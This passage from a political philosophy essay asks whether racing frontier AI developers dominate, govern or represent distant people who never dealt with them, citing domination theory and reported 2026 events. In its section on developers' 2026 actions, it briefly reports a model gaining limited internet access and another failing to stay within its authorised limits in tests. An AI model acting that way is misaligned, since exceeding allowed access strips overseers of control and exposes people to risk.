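Gädeke argues in *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2020) that a mugger dominates his victim only if social norms or institutions support his power. If the police would stop him as soon as they arrived, he is merely taking an opportunity. In a sexist society that tolerates attacks on women, he dominates the women he notices in the park, because he would get away with attacking them. He doesn't dominate the men, although he could shoot them too.

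Gädeke adds that a woman in this society can suffer *systemic domination* even if no man has power over her in particular, for example because she works on a helpdesk for women and lives only with women. She still depends on what Gädeke calls the "impersonal, accumulated will" of everyone who keeps the sexist norms going. Gädeke calls these people peripheral agents, and they might not dominate anyone themselves. Pettit would say the woman is only at risk of domination.

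Investors, chip makers, engineers and paying subscribers could be the peripheral agents of an AI race. But sexism is an imperfect comparison, because sexist norms mark women as inferior, while developers can race without having any view of the people of B. Gädeke's remarks about a state of nature fit better. She thinks domination is endemic there, even without a formal system of norms, because nothing restrains the forceful, and that people could overcome it by setting up effective institutions. No international body can stop a frontier developer, and the people of B have no legislature of their own that could.

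Other writers think the powerful are dominated too. In an example from Sharon Krause, her mother tells her to take smaller, more "ladylike" steps. Perhaps a patriarchal ideology dominates them both. William Clare Roberts finds a similar idea in Marx, that market forces dominate people. Even if a producer thinks it would be better to make something else, he must make what is most profitable or lose his business to those who do.

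Roberts's view gives developers their best defence. A chief executive who would like to slow down, and a farmer in B who would like her to, could both be subject to the same market. But they aren't subject to it in the same way, because the executive can resign, probably with a good deal of money, while the farmer has no way to escape the risk.

A closer comparison for the people of B comes from the nineteenth-century labour republicans, whom the political theorist Alex Gourevitch studies. They complained that a worker without land or tools could refuse any particular boss but couldn't refuse to have one. The people of B are in much the same position when one developer withdraws and another takes its place, because they are still endangered. A theory that covers only their relation to the developer that left would leave this out.

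Unlike the weather, markets are made by people, who can change them, so the people of B have someone to complain to. But this doesn't show that the market itself dominates them. One might argue that it can't, since a market has no more will than the weather does.

### Agents who could change the structure

Two intermediate positions connect structures more closely to agents. One, which the philosopher Rafeeq Hasan calls the *facilitation view*, is that structures give agents the power to dominate but don't dominate anyone themselves. Marriage law once gave husbands power over their wives, but a wife's complaint of domination was still against her husband. Similarly, investors and permissive laws give a developer its power, but it is the developer that exposes people to the risk. Maheshwari and Nyholm's account of dominating risks is compatible with either view, since they intend it to cover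 risks that arise from many people's uncoordinated actions.

On the other position, people are answerable for a structure if they could jointly change it. Young thinks that everyone who contributes to an unjust process shares a responsibility to organise with others to change it, even if they have done nothing blameworthy. *Who Should Fight Domination?* (Gädeke 2021) also assigns political responsibility to dominators, peripheral agents and the dominated. This seems hard on the people of B, who have no dealings with the developers and do little to keep the race going.

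Marin argues in *Structural Responsibility* that people can transform a structure by acting within it. She criticises the assumption that structures mainly constrain people and that change has to come from outside. A developer may be relying on that assumption if it says it can't be answerable for a race it can't change.

When new recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice, which he calls a "Race to the Top". This is his own account of his own company, but if it is even partly true, one developer's restraint can lead to more restraint elsewhere, and it is wrong to model that restraint as a withdrawal after which another developer simply takes its place.

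The influence can also make things worse. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence encourages others to race, so the company helps to create the pressure it cites, even if it doesn't intend to. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, argues that some agents have structural power, against the intuition that agents have power only through their intentional actions. If he is right, a leading developer may have power over its rivals' pace just by being ahead.

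### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped this pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

In July, senior employees of several leading developers signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). In September, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* of a commercial race to the bottom and argued that the industry must slow down. He preferred regulation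 because it would also cover companies that refused to cooperate, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. Anthropic has also said that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing (quoted in Downes 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

Yet developers did slow down on their own. Over the summer OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October with tighter security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised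 limits in tests.

Anthropic then postponed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between 12% and 23% of a lead of 6 to 12 months. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and that the company may wait longer if its safeguards aren't ready in January.

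So competition leaves developers some choice. Amodei says Anthropic would stop altogether if it concluded that AI can't be built safely. But these pauses lasted weeks, and no developer stopped competing. Anthropic released a cheaper model on 7 October, and OpenAI began rolling out a new interface the same day, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. The record shows that a developer can delay a training run, but it offers much less evidence on whether one could stop for years without a rival taking its place.

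On the agent-based view, the pauses also don't make the people of B less dominated. Lovett denies that the powerful can reduce domination by regulating themselves, since they can change their minds, and those who pause keep the power to resume.

Whether competition forces developers to race depends on what they want and expect. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model has four possible outcomes, depending on the gap between the players, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control and the players' uncertainty about the prize. Both may pause, both may race, or the leader may pause while the laggard races. In the fourth, called Trust, both would rather pause but each fears that the other won't.

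A developer that sincerely asks its rivals to slow down with it is probably claiming to be in something like the Trust case. Competition then explains why it doesn't stop alone, but not why it should be free to refuse a joint agreement. Amodei's position is more complicated, because he also calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants to keep authoritarian states from building AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. If he is right, the American developers don't control the danger even as a group.

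### A say in which decision?

The all-subjected principle gives people a say in decisions to which they are subject. Five developers each decided on a 2% risk, and together their decisions expose the people of B to a 9.6% risk that nobody decided on.

The people of B could ask for a say in each of the five decisions. But a vote in only one of them would let them reduce the total by at most 1.8 percentage points, and by nothing if another developer replaced the one they stopped. They need a say over whether the race continues, but there may be no meeting where anyone decides that.

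Many markets also expose people to forces that no one controls. A coffee grower, for example, can lose her farm because of a world price that no one sets. If exposure to impersonal forces were enough to give people a democratic say, she would have a claim against everyone who buys coffee, and probably against everyone who grows it. Structural domination alone would then extend the demos almost as far as Goodin's version of the all-affected principle does.

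Frontier AI differs from coffee because so few agents would have to agree. The heads of five companies could meet in one room. When Amodei published his September essay, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his proposals the same day. Within a week, four chatbot subscribers sued the companies, arguing that they had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

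Whether or not the suit succeeds, it shows that part of the structure comes from identifiable decisions. Legislators make competition law and can change it, and Amodei had asked the government to enable talks between the companies. The suit also shows that American subscribers can go to court over a slowdown that might give them less for their money. The people of B have no court in which to object to a race that might kill them.

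The proposals of late November would require further decisions. Amodei suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and that government have the power to block training. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. Somebody would have to set those limits. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, the United States had passed no new law on the subject. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford.

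Other critics object to letting the companies choose the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be permitted to regulate itself, and The American Conservative calls the plan a cartel. The people of B have reason to share this worry. If the five developers agreed on a common pace and could enforce it, they would control nearly all of the 9.6%. They would then be a group that can act together, which is what Pettit and Lovett require of a dominator, and none could claim that its rivals left it no choice. An agreement could make the people of B much safer and also give them a clearer claim to a say.

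Without an agreement, structural domination supports a less definite claim, close to Young's view of responsibility. The companies and states that could jointly set limits may owe it to the people of B to try, and to include them in the effort. The people of B would then have a place in negotiations but no vote on any particular training run, and someone would still have to decide who speaks for them.

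Even a place in the negotiations might be worth little if nobody could check compliance with the resulting agreement. Satellites can count missiles, but The New Indian Express points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. Until someone solves that problem, each developer can cheat on a common limit and cite the others' possible cheating as a reason to keep racing. Each developer can still reduce its own 2% without waiting for the others.

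## Are AI companies governments over people who never joined them?

A frontier developer gives its staff orders, forbids some uses of its models, and closes the accounts of customers who break its terms. If a state did these things, people would call it government, and some philosophers and lawyers think the word fits companies too. If they are right, the people of state B might be able to claim political subjection without showing that state A rules them, because firm F could be their ruler.

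### What makes a company's power governmental

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson begins the second chapter of *Private Government*, her 2017 book about work, by describing an imaginary government. It assigns almost everyone a superior whom they must obey. The superiors' orders can be arbitrary and change without notice, and there is usually no appeal. People can't elect or remove their superiors and have no right to be consulted. Anderson thinks many American employees work under a government like this.

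Elizabeth Anderson uses "government" to mean any organised relation of power, including the one between a firm and its employees, as she explains in the podcast interview *Guest Elizabeth Anderson on Private Government (Part One)*. She calls a government private with regard to certain people if it is none of their business. A tyranny is therefore a private government even though it is a state.

Anderson answers the objection that employees can quit by pointing out that Mussolini was a dictator even though Italians could emigrate. She also holds that only a small minority of workers have a viable way to leave, according to *Talking About Private Government*, a review of the economic arguments against her.

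*In Defense of Workplace Democracy* (Landemore and Ferreras, 2016) examines the *firm–state analogy*, the argument that if firms are enough like states, they too should be democratic. The paper rejects several objections to the analogy, including that shareholders own the firm, that workers consent to their managers' authority and that workers can leave. Critics also point out that the state's authority reaches much further into people's lives, and that only the state may use physical force. An employer may have to call the police to remove a sacked worker from the building, for example.

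In *The New Governors* (2018), the law professor Kate Klonick likewise compared companies to governments, but over their own users. She studied how Facebook, YouTube and Twitter decided what people could post. Facebook's early moderators had little guidance beyond removing whatever made them feel bad. The company later wrote detailed rules, trained people to apply them and let some users appeal. Klonick thought the result resembled a legal system, though one with little accountability to its users.

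In a 2017 essay on Amazon, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale called such power *functional sovereignty*. A state is sovereign over a territory, but a company can take over a single function of government, such as settling disputes between buyers and sellers. A merchant who loses a dispute on Amazon can still go to court, but she may not dare to if most of her sales depend on the site.

The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* that whoever controls the computing systems people use to deal with one another has the power to govern those dealings. Software can enforce a rule by making it impossible to break. A driver can exceed a speed limit, but nobody can post a message that a site's software blocks. So people can be ruled even if they can't disobey, and the fact that a farmer in B can't disobey F's permit doesn't prove that nobody rules her. But her case differs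 from Lazar's because a 1% chance of extinction doesn't direct what people do, as software does.

These writers mostly describe companies that make and enforce rules for people, settle disputes about those rules, and are hard to leave. The table shows how these features apply to three groups.

| Group | Does F make rules for them? | How does F enforce the rules? | Who settles disputes? | Can they leave? |
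|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Yes | Discipline and dismissal | Mostly managers | Depends on their other job prospects |
| Users | Yes, through terms of use and built-in refusals | Refusals and closed accounts | Mostly F | Yes, while good alternatives exist |
| People in B with no dealings with F | No | There is nothing to enforce | There are no disputes under F's rules | They can't escape the risk |

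### Employees and users

F's engineers are probably among the minority of workers who could easily find another job, so Anderson's description fits them less well than it fits a warehouse worker. But an AI company can try to control people even after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the demand after Vox reported it.

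The analogy is stronger for poorer workers. *Time* reported in 2023 that Kenyans had earned less than two dollars an hour labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI through a contractor. A firm like F might therefore govern a few people in B as workers, while their neighbours have no dealings with the firm.

Giving employees control of F wouldn't help those neighbours. *Migration and demos in the democratic firm* (2023) draws on a case study of a worker-owned firm to argue that workplace democracy raises new questions about who belongs in the firm's demos. F's employees might also favour the training run more than A's voters do, since they would profit more from it.

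Users come under a company's rules in a different way. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask whether the norms built into an AI system can subject or coerce the people who use it. In one of their examples, an AI assistant stops you from buying meat because its norms forbid it. They doubt that the assistant is exercising authority, since it doesn't claim that you have a duty to avoid meat. It is more like a self-driving car with a speed cap, which limits your speed without ordering you to slow down.

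Steingrüber and Baum think the more pressing question is whether the assistant coerces you. If it does, the coercer is whoever chose the norms, and the assistant is only the means. Similarly, an abusive partner can coerce someone by limiting what she can do with her bank account. Steingrüber and Baum count restricting people's freedom to act as they wish as coercion. Abizadeh defines coercion much more narrowly, in terms of force and threats.

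Even on this broad definition, the assistant coerces you only if you have no good alternative. If you can easily buy the meat yourself or use another assistant, you are no worse off than a customer of a vegan supermarket who can shop elsewhere. It would be different if everyone had to use that assistant to buy food.

Coercion wouldn't automatically entitle users to a democratic say over the norms, either. Steingrüber and Baum think an advocate of such a say must also show that the coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic procedure could justify it, and that leaving the choice to experts couldn't prevent the wrong just as well. They find problems with each claim. Any voting procedure relies on moral assumptions, such as those about equality, that some affected people may reject. The norms everyone can agree on may be too minimal to regulate an AI system. Experts who don't know which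 moral theory is true might still justify a choice by giving each theory some weight. Steingrüber and Baum tentatively suggest combining expert judgement with public participation, and preventing AI monopolies.

Competition protects users, who can leave a company whose norms they dislike, but it may endanger everyone else. In the earlier example, five competing developers together run a 9.6% risk of killing everyone, while one alone runs a 2% risk. Having five assistants to choose from doesn't benefit the farmer in B if she uses none of them.

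Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, argues that technology companies already dominate users, because they can influence what users do and think without being accountable to those users. He describes a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements on other devices won't spoil the surprise. The man changes his behaviour although no advertiser has interfered with him. This is a mild case, since he could go to a jeweller's instead.

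Hamilton's other concern extends beyond users. He thinks technology executives and foreign parties can use social media to influence a country's elections, and that national institutions struggle to hold multinational companies accountable. A person in B who has never used social media still has to live under the government that other people elected. If a foreign company swung the election, she would have a serious complaint that it helped choose her rulers, but that complaint isn't about being in physical danger.

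### People who never joined

Some people never sign up for an AI system but still live under decisions that others make with it. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, includes them among the people whom AI developers and deployers dominate. She concentrates on systems for healthcare, finance, the courts and public administration, because people can't opt out of these as they can social media. In one of her cases, the Dutch authorities handled parents' claims for childcare benefits with a system that the parents hadn't chosen and that was more likely to flag people without Dutch nationality as fraud risks.

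If B's government used F's system to allocate benefits, F could partly govern a farmer who had never dealt with it. F's norms would influence whether she got any money, and she couldn't apply to a different government. But her main ruler would still be B's government, which chose the system and could replace it. The Dutch government resigned over the benefits scandal in 2021. Voters in B could likewise punish their government for using a bad system, though they couldn't vote out F's managers.

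Maas also makes the broader claim that potentially successful innovators dominate everyone in modern digital societies. This domination is interpersonal when an unregulated innovation reaches someone, and systemic the rest of the time, because the next one might reach them. She blames a socio-economic order in which companies release new technology first and those who object have to prove it is harmful.

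Maas's claim describes the people of B better than the workplace analogy does. They needn't be F's customers, and they too may have to prove that F's system is dangerous before anyone will stop it. But "potential innovators" don't have power over anyone yet, so Pettit would see only a risk of domination. The claim also covers only people in digital societies, which excludes a subsistence farmer whose life doesn't depend on computers, even though F's system would kill her too.

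Suppose the farmer has no dealings with F at all, even through her government. F makes no rules for her, so it has nothing to enforce against her and no disputes with her to settle. The only feature left is the difficulty of leaving, which is extreme in her case. But defenders of the workplace analogy cite that difficulty to show that workers don't freely consent to their employers' orders. Since F gives the farmer no orders, the difficulty of leaving shows only that a danger is hard to avoid.

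In Anderson's phrase "private government", the word "private" therefore fits F, but "government" doesn't. The training run is private with regard to the people of B because F and A treat it as none of those people's business. But a decision can be private in this sense without being an act of government. For example, a couple doesn't govern their neighbours by deciding to have a fourth child, even though the decision is none of the neighbours' business.

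A defender of the people of B could reply that F does make one rule that matters to them, because it has to decide how much danger is acceptable before it trains a system. In the nuclear industry a public regulator makes that sort of decision, so F seems to have taken over a function of government, much as Amazon has by settling some disputes. If F's managers accept a 1% risk, the rest of the world has to bear it too.

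This explains why it is disturbing to leave such a decision to a company. But the rule binds F's engineers and requires nothing of the farmer. A nuclear regulator that limits radiation leaks governs the power stations, while a power station that sets its own limit governs only itself, perhaps very badly. People nearby may suffer for it, but they don't become its subjects. Exposure to a risk doesn't seem to make people subjects unless someone also makes rules for them, at least if being governed is supposed to be different from being in danger.

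### Would the ruler be the firm or the state?

Even if exposure counts as rule, it is still unclear whether F or A is the ruler. The answer may depend on whether A has delegated power to F, tolerates what F does or cannot control F.

In 2001, the International Law Commission set out the rules in international law for when a private company's conduct counts as a state's own. It counts if the state's law gives the company governmental authority and the company is using it, as when a private firm guards prisoners. It also counts if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state adopts the conduct as its own. For example, after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice held that the occupation became an act of Iran once Iran's leaders endorsed and prolonged it.

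A state does not make a company's acts its own just by licensing the company. F's training run would probably be A's own act if A had ordered the system for its army, but not if A only permitted the run. A would still be responsible for issuing the permit, since that was A's own act.

The nearest real arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, use an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee these measures. The accord isn't legally enforceable, but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution".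 Amazon's founder and Microsoft executives attended the meeting but didn't sign.

Comparing the accord to a constitution is misleading because constitutions normally create offices with power over the public. The accord doesn't even create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe one way of testing models, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Its signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

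The government is leaving the companies to do their own supervision, which a regulator might do instead, so one could call this delegation. But the accord gives the companies no authority over anyone in another country, so it can't turn them into agents through whom the United States governs foreigners.

Toleration describes the accord better. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The president had been somewhat more interventionist in June, when he ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, suggests that the accord moved away from such intervention.

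The government has stayed involved since then. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. On 3 December officials met the signatories and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of December, and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January. They will also "aim to" have their board committees review compliance by the end of January.

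These dates make it a little harder for the government to claim that it has nothing to do with the companies' safety decisions. But telling a company when to hire an auditor doesn't amount to directing it to train a model. If one of these companies caused a disaster, the charge that the United States had failed to regulate it would be stronger than the charge that the company had acted on the government's behalf.

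It would be harder to argue that the United States can't control its developers. The accord says it might make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations, which suggests that keeping them voluntary is a political choice. But a government might be unable to control a company because its officials don't know enough to recognise a dangerous model, or because the company can move its work abroad. If A couldn't stop F, it would be odd to say that A rules the people of B through F, and only F would be left as a possible ruler.

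Attribution settles only whose act the training run is, so it can't turn a danger into a form of government. If the run doesn't govern the people of B when F carries it out, a court can't change that by attributing it to A. If it does govern them, they may have two rulers, F and A. Similarly, Anderson thinks the American state sets the constitution of the workplace by letting most employers fire people at will, but employers still give the orders.

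### Can a firm that obeys its own state rule anyone?

A might object that F can't rule people abroad because it isn't sovereign. F pays taxes, follows A's laws and would have to close if A withdrew its permit.

The objection fails because a body can rule people and still have a superior. A mayor governs a city even though the national parliament could abolish her office. A company can also govern people who never joined it while subject to its own state's law. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the English East India Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The Company went on to run courts and keep an army of more than 200,000 men. Parliament supervised it increasingly closely from 1773, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858. The Company answered to British law, but it was surely still a government to the Bengalis, who paid its taxes and had no vote for the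 Parliament that supervised it.

American law offers a smaller example. In the 1940s a shipbuilding company owned the town of Chickasaw, Alabama. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, was told to stop handing out religious literature on a pavement there. She refused, and Alabama convicted her of trespassing. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1946, reasoning that the town worked like any other, so its owner couldn't suppress free speech there. Marsh could claim this protection against the company without being its employee or customer.

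F could therefore obey A's law and still rule people. But the East India Company taxed Bengalis and judged their disputes, and Marsh had to obey a company town's rules or face arrest. F does nothing comparable to people in B when it trains its system.

F could come closer to governing people in B if B's courts, police and tax office all depended on its systems and B could no longer practically replace them. F could then dictate terms to B's officials and, through them, to the farmer. She would have a strong case for calling F her government, and that case would be just as strong if F's systems had no chance of killing her.

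## Does promising to benefit all humanity make a developer answerable to it?

The leading AI developers say they work for the good of everyone alive, a claim chemical companies rarely make about their plants. A firm like F may make no rules for the people of state B and still publicly claim to act for their benefit. That claim might make F answerable to them, or even make them its subjects.

### What the developers have promised

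OpenAI states in its Charter that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", and adds, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A *fiduciary* holds power over other people's affairs and must use it for their benefit, as a trustee must with a child's inheritance. The Charter dates from 2018, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). In *Our principles* (April 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the mission and wrote that AI laboratories shouldn't make the key decisions about AI by themselves.

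Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits the company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (quoted in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). When Anthropic announced a new trustee, it described its mission as "ensuring a safe transition through transformative AI", which doesn't mention who benefits.

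Both companies have built these missions into their legal structure. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founding charter ruled out "the private gain of any person", as quoted in The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*. OpenAI later proposed ending the nonprofit's control over its business but dropped the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has appointed every director of OpenAI Group, which has the same mission. The Group is a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company that must pursue a stated public benefit as well as returns for its investors. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the shares when the restructuring closed, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

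On safety and security, the Group's directors must consider only the mission, not their shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation can also stop the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds. These constraints are real on paper, but all except one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the Group's board at the start, so they were mostly supervising themselves. A critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because nothing showed that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies the accountability of nonprofits, points out in Fortune (2026) that neither mission explicitly mentions safety, which will make it hard to hold the boards accountable for it.

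Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no nonprofit controls it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial stake in the company who choose part of its board. According to Anthropic, their appointees became a majority when Vas Narasimhan joined the board. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the trustees had their majority, objects that stockholders can apparently overrule or even abolish the Trust. If so, a board majority may not protect the mission when stockholders want something that conflicts with it.

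### Who can hold them to it

In American law, the beneficiaries of a charity usually can't sue to enforce its purpose, because they are an indefinite group. The state attorney general does it for them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that Delaware's Attorney General legally represents OpenAI's beneficiaries, "i.e., 'all of humanity'".

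Delaware has about a million inhabitants, or one in every 8,000 people alive, and only its voters elect the Attorney General. A farmer in B therefore has an official legal representative in Delaware whom she didn't choose, can't remove, and has probably never heard of.

California's role is similar. In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI accepted that the nonprofit's directors owe duties to its "public beneficiaries". It promised to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, meet the Attorney General's office regularly, and give 21 days' notice before letting the Group change its mission. But the only parties are OpenAI and the Attorney General, who take disputes to a court in San Francisco and can end the agreement at any time if both consent in writing. The memorandum also commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in California,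 and notes that the company provides thousands of jobs there and will generate tax revenue for the state. So the Attorney General, who is supposed to restrain OpenAI for everyone's sake, also has local reasons to want it to grow.

In her 2007 article *Accountability in an Unequal World*, the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein calls this kind of arrangement *surrogate accountability*, in which a third party sanctions the powerful on behalf of people who can't do so themselves. It can work. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* urged the two attorneys general to protect the public as OpenAI's beneficiaries, and the attorneys general persuaded OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control. The letter's argument didn't depend on its signatories being American, and people in B could write a letter too. But they couldn't compel either official to read it, and neither official would lose votes by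 neglecting them.

The people of B have even less recourse under the law of public benefit corporations. Delaware requires the directors of such a company to balance the interests of stockholders, the public benefit, and the interests of everyone materially affected by its conduct. But under the same statute, this requirement gives directors no duty to a person merely because she has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Only stockholders can sue over the balancing, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Once Anthropic's shares trade publicly, the farmer could qualify to sue by buying $2 million worth of them.

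### Two chief executives at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026 Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of AI. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei warned that badly managed AI could endanger "humanity as a whole". He promised by video that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make its releases safe, but he thought managing the risks was "ultimately bigger than any one company". Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and for common standards for testing models and reporting serious incidents.

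Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, adds that Altman would allow companies to train a model only if they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control. By Altman's standard, F's training run, with its 1% risk, should never begin. Even a 0.1% risk would mean 8.2 million expected deaths. But real developers have no agreed way to calculate the risk, so a company could endorse this standard, estimate its own risk at zero, and continue training.

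He also denied having any right to decide for the world. He said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that governments accountable to their people should help shape them. According to Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026), he warned that anyone who claims to be the only trustworthy steward of AI could use this belief "to justify almost anything else".

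This would be more reassuring to the people of B if the government that could stop F were accountable to them. The American government answers to Americans, so moving a decision from San Francisco to Washington gives a Peruvian no more control over it. International rules might help her more, but the American representative at the meeting opposed a global regulator. Britain, France and China each called for stronger public regulation of some kind.

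### Saying what a company is for

On the most modest reading, "for the benefit of humanity" states a purpose. A toymaker may exist to delight children, but it doesn't speak for them or claim authority over them. Its purpose guides the staff and perhaps attracts customers.

A stated purpose can still bind a company more than a slogan does. OpenAI's nonprofit has a legal duty to pursue its mission, and its directors would breach that duty if they spent its money on personal luxuries. A stated purpose also gives critics a standard for judging the company. If nearly all the benefits of F's system went to state A while everyone on Earth bore the risk, F would struggle to claim that it was benefiting *all* of humanity.

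But a duty to benefit people isn't always a duty owed to them. If I promise you I will feed your cat, I owe that duty to you, not to the cat. Similarly, a company's duty to pursue its mission may be owed to the state that granted its legal form, to its donors, or to employees who joined because of it. The people it is supposed to benefit need not be among those who can demand that it keep its word.

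### Speaking for people who didn't ask

A developer might instead be claiming to *represent* humanity. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin examined two simple accounts of what makes someone a representative. On the *authorisation* account, a representative is someone who has been given the right to act for others. On the *accountability* account, a representative is someone who must later answer to the people they acted for. Pitkin found both accounts incomplete because they leave out what a representative should do while in the role, which is to act in people's interests and be responsive to what they want.

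Developers do poorly on all of this. Nobody in B authorised F. If F's system killed everyone, nobody would be left to hold F to account. F might still act in people's interests by luck or good judgement, but it has no reliable way to find out what they want, and nothing obliges it to respond to them.

In *The Representative Claim* (2010), Michael Saward argues that representation begins when someone claims to stand for a group, rather than with an election. Other people can then accept or reject the claim. The singer Bono is a common example in this literature. He said that he represented many Africans who had no voice, admitted that they hadn't asked him to, and hoped that they were glad he did.

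Saward also distinguishes between a group as the claimant portrays it and the actual people in it. In its mission, OpenAI portrays a humanity that wants artificial general intelligence, provided it is safe and everyone shares in the benefits. Many actual people may not want it at all. A developer that asks only how to share the benefits has already decided for them that it should be built.

For Saward, the legitimacy of the claim depends mainly on whether the people concerned accept it under reasonable conditions of judgement. The farmer's silence isn't acceptance, since she may never have heard of F. It is also unclear what acceptance by humanity would mean when 8.2 billion people disagree with one another. Even if all of them rejected F's claim tomorrow, F would lose only the right to call itself their representative and could still go ahead with the training run.

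Laura Montanaro is more hopeful about self-appointed representatives. In *Who Elected Oxfam?* (2017) she argues that they can be democratically legitimate if the people affected can authorise them and hold them to account without elections, such as by joining, protesting or withdrawing support. She therefore asks whether the people affected by a representative's decisions are the same people who in practice give it its mandate. A charity that listens only to its donors fails this test. So would F, because it depends on investors, customers and A's government, and the farmer has no support to withdraw from it.

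It isn't obvious that real developers make representative claims. OpenAI's Charter commits it to act "in the best interests of humanity", but one can act in people's best interests without representing them politically, as a doctor does for her patients. Altman's warning about self-appointed stewards also suggests that he doesn't claim to represent humanity. At the Security Council, he and Amodei represented at most their own companies.

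### Deciding on humanity's behalf

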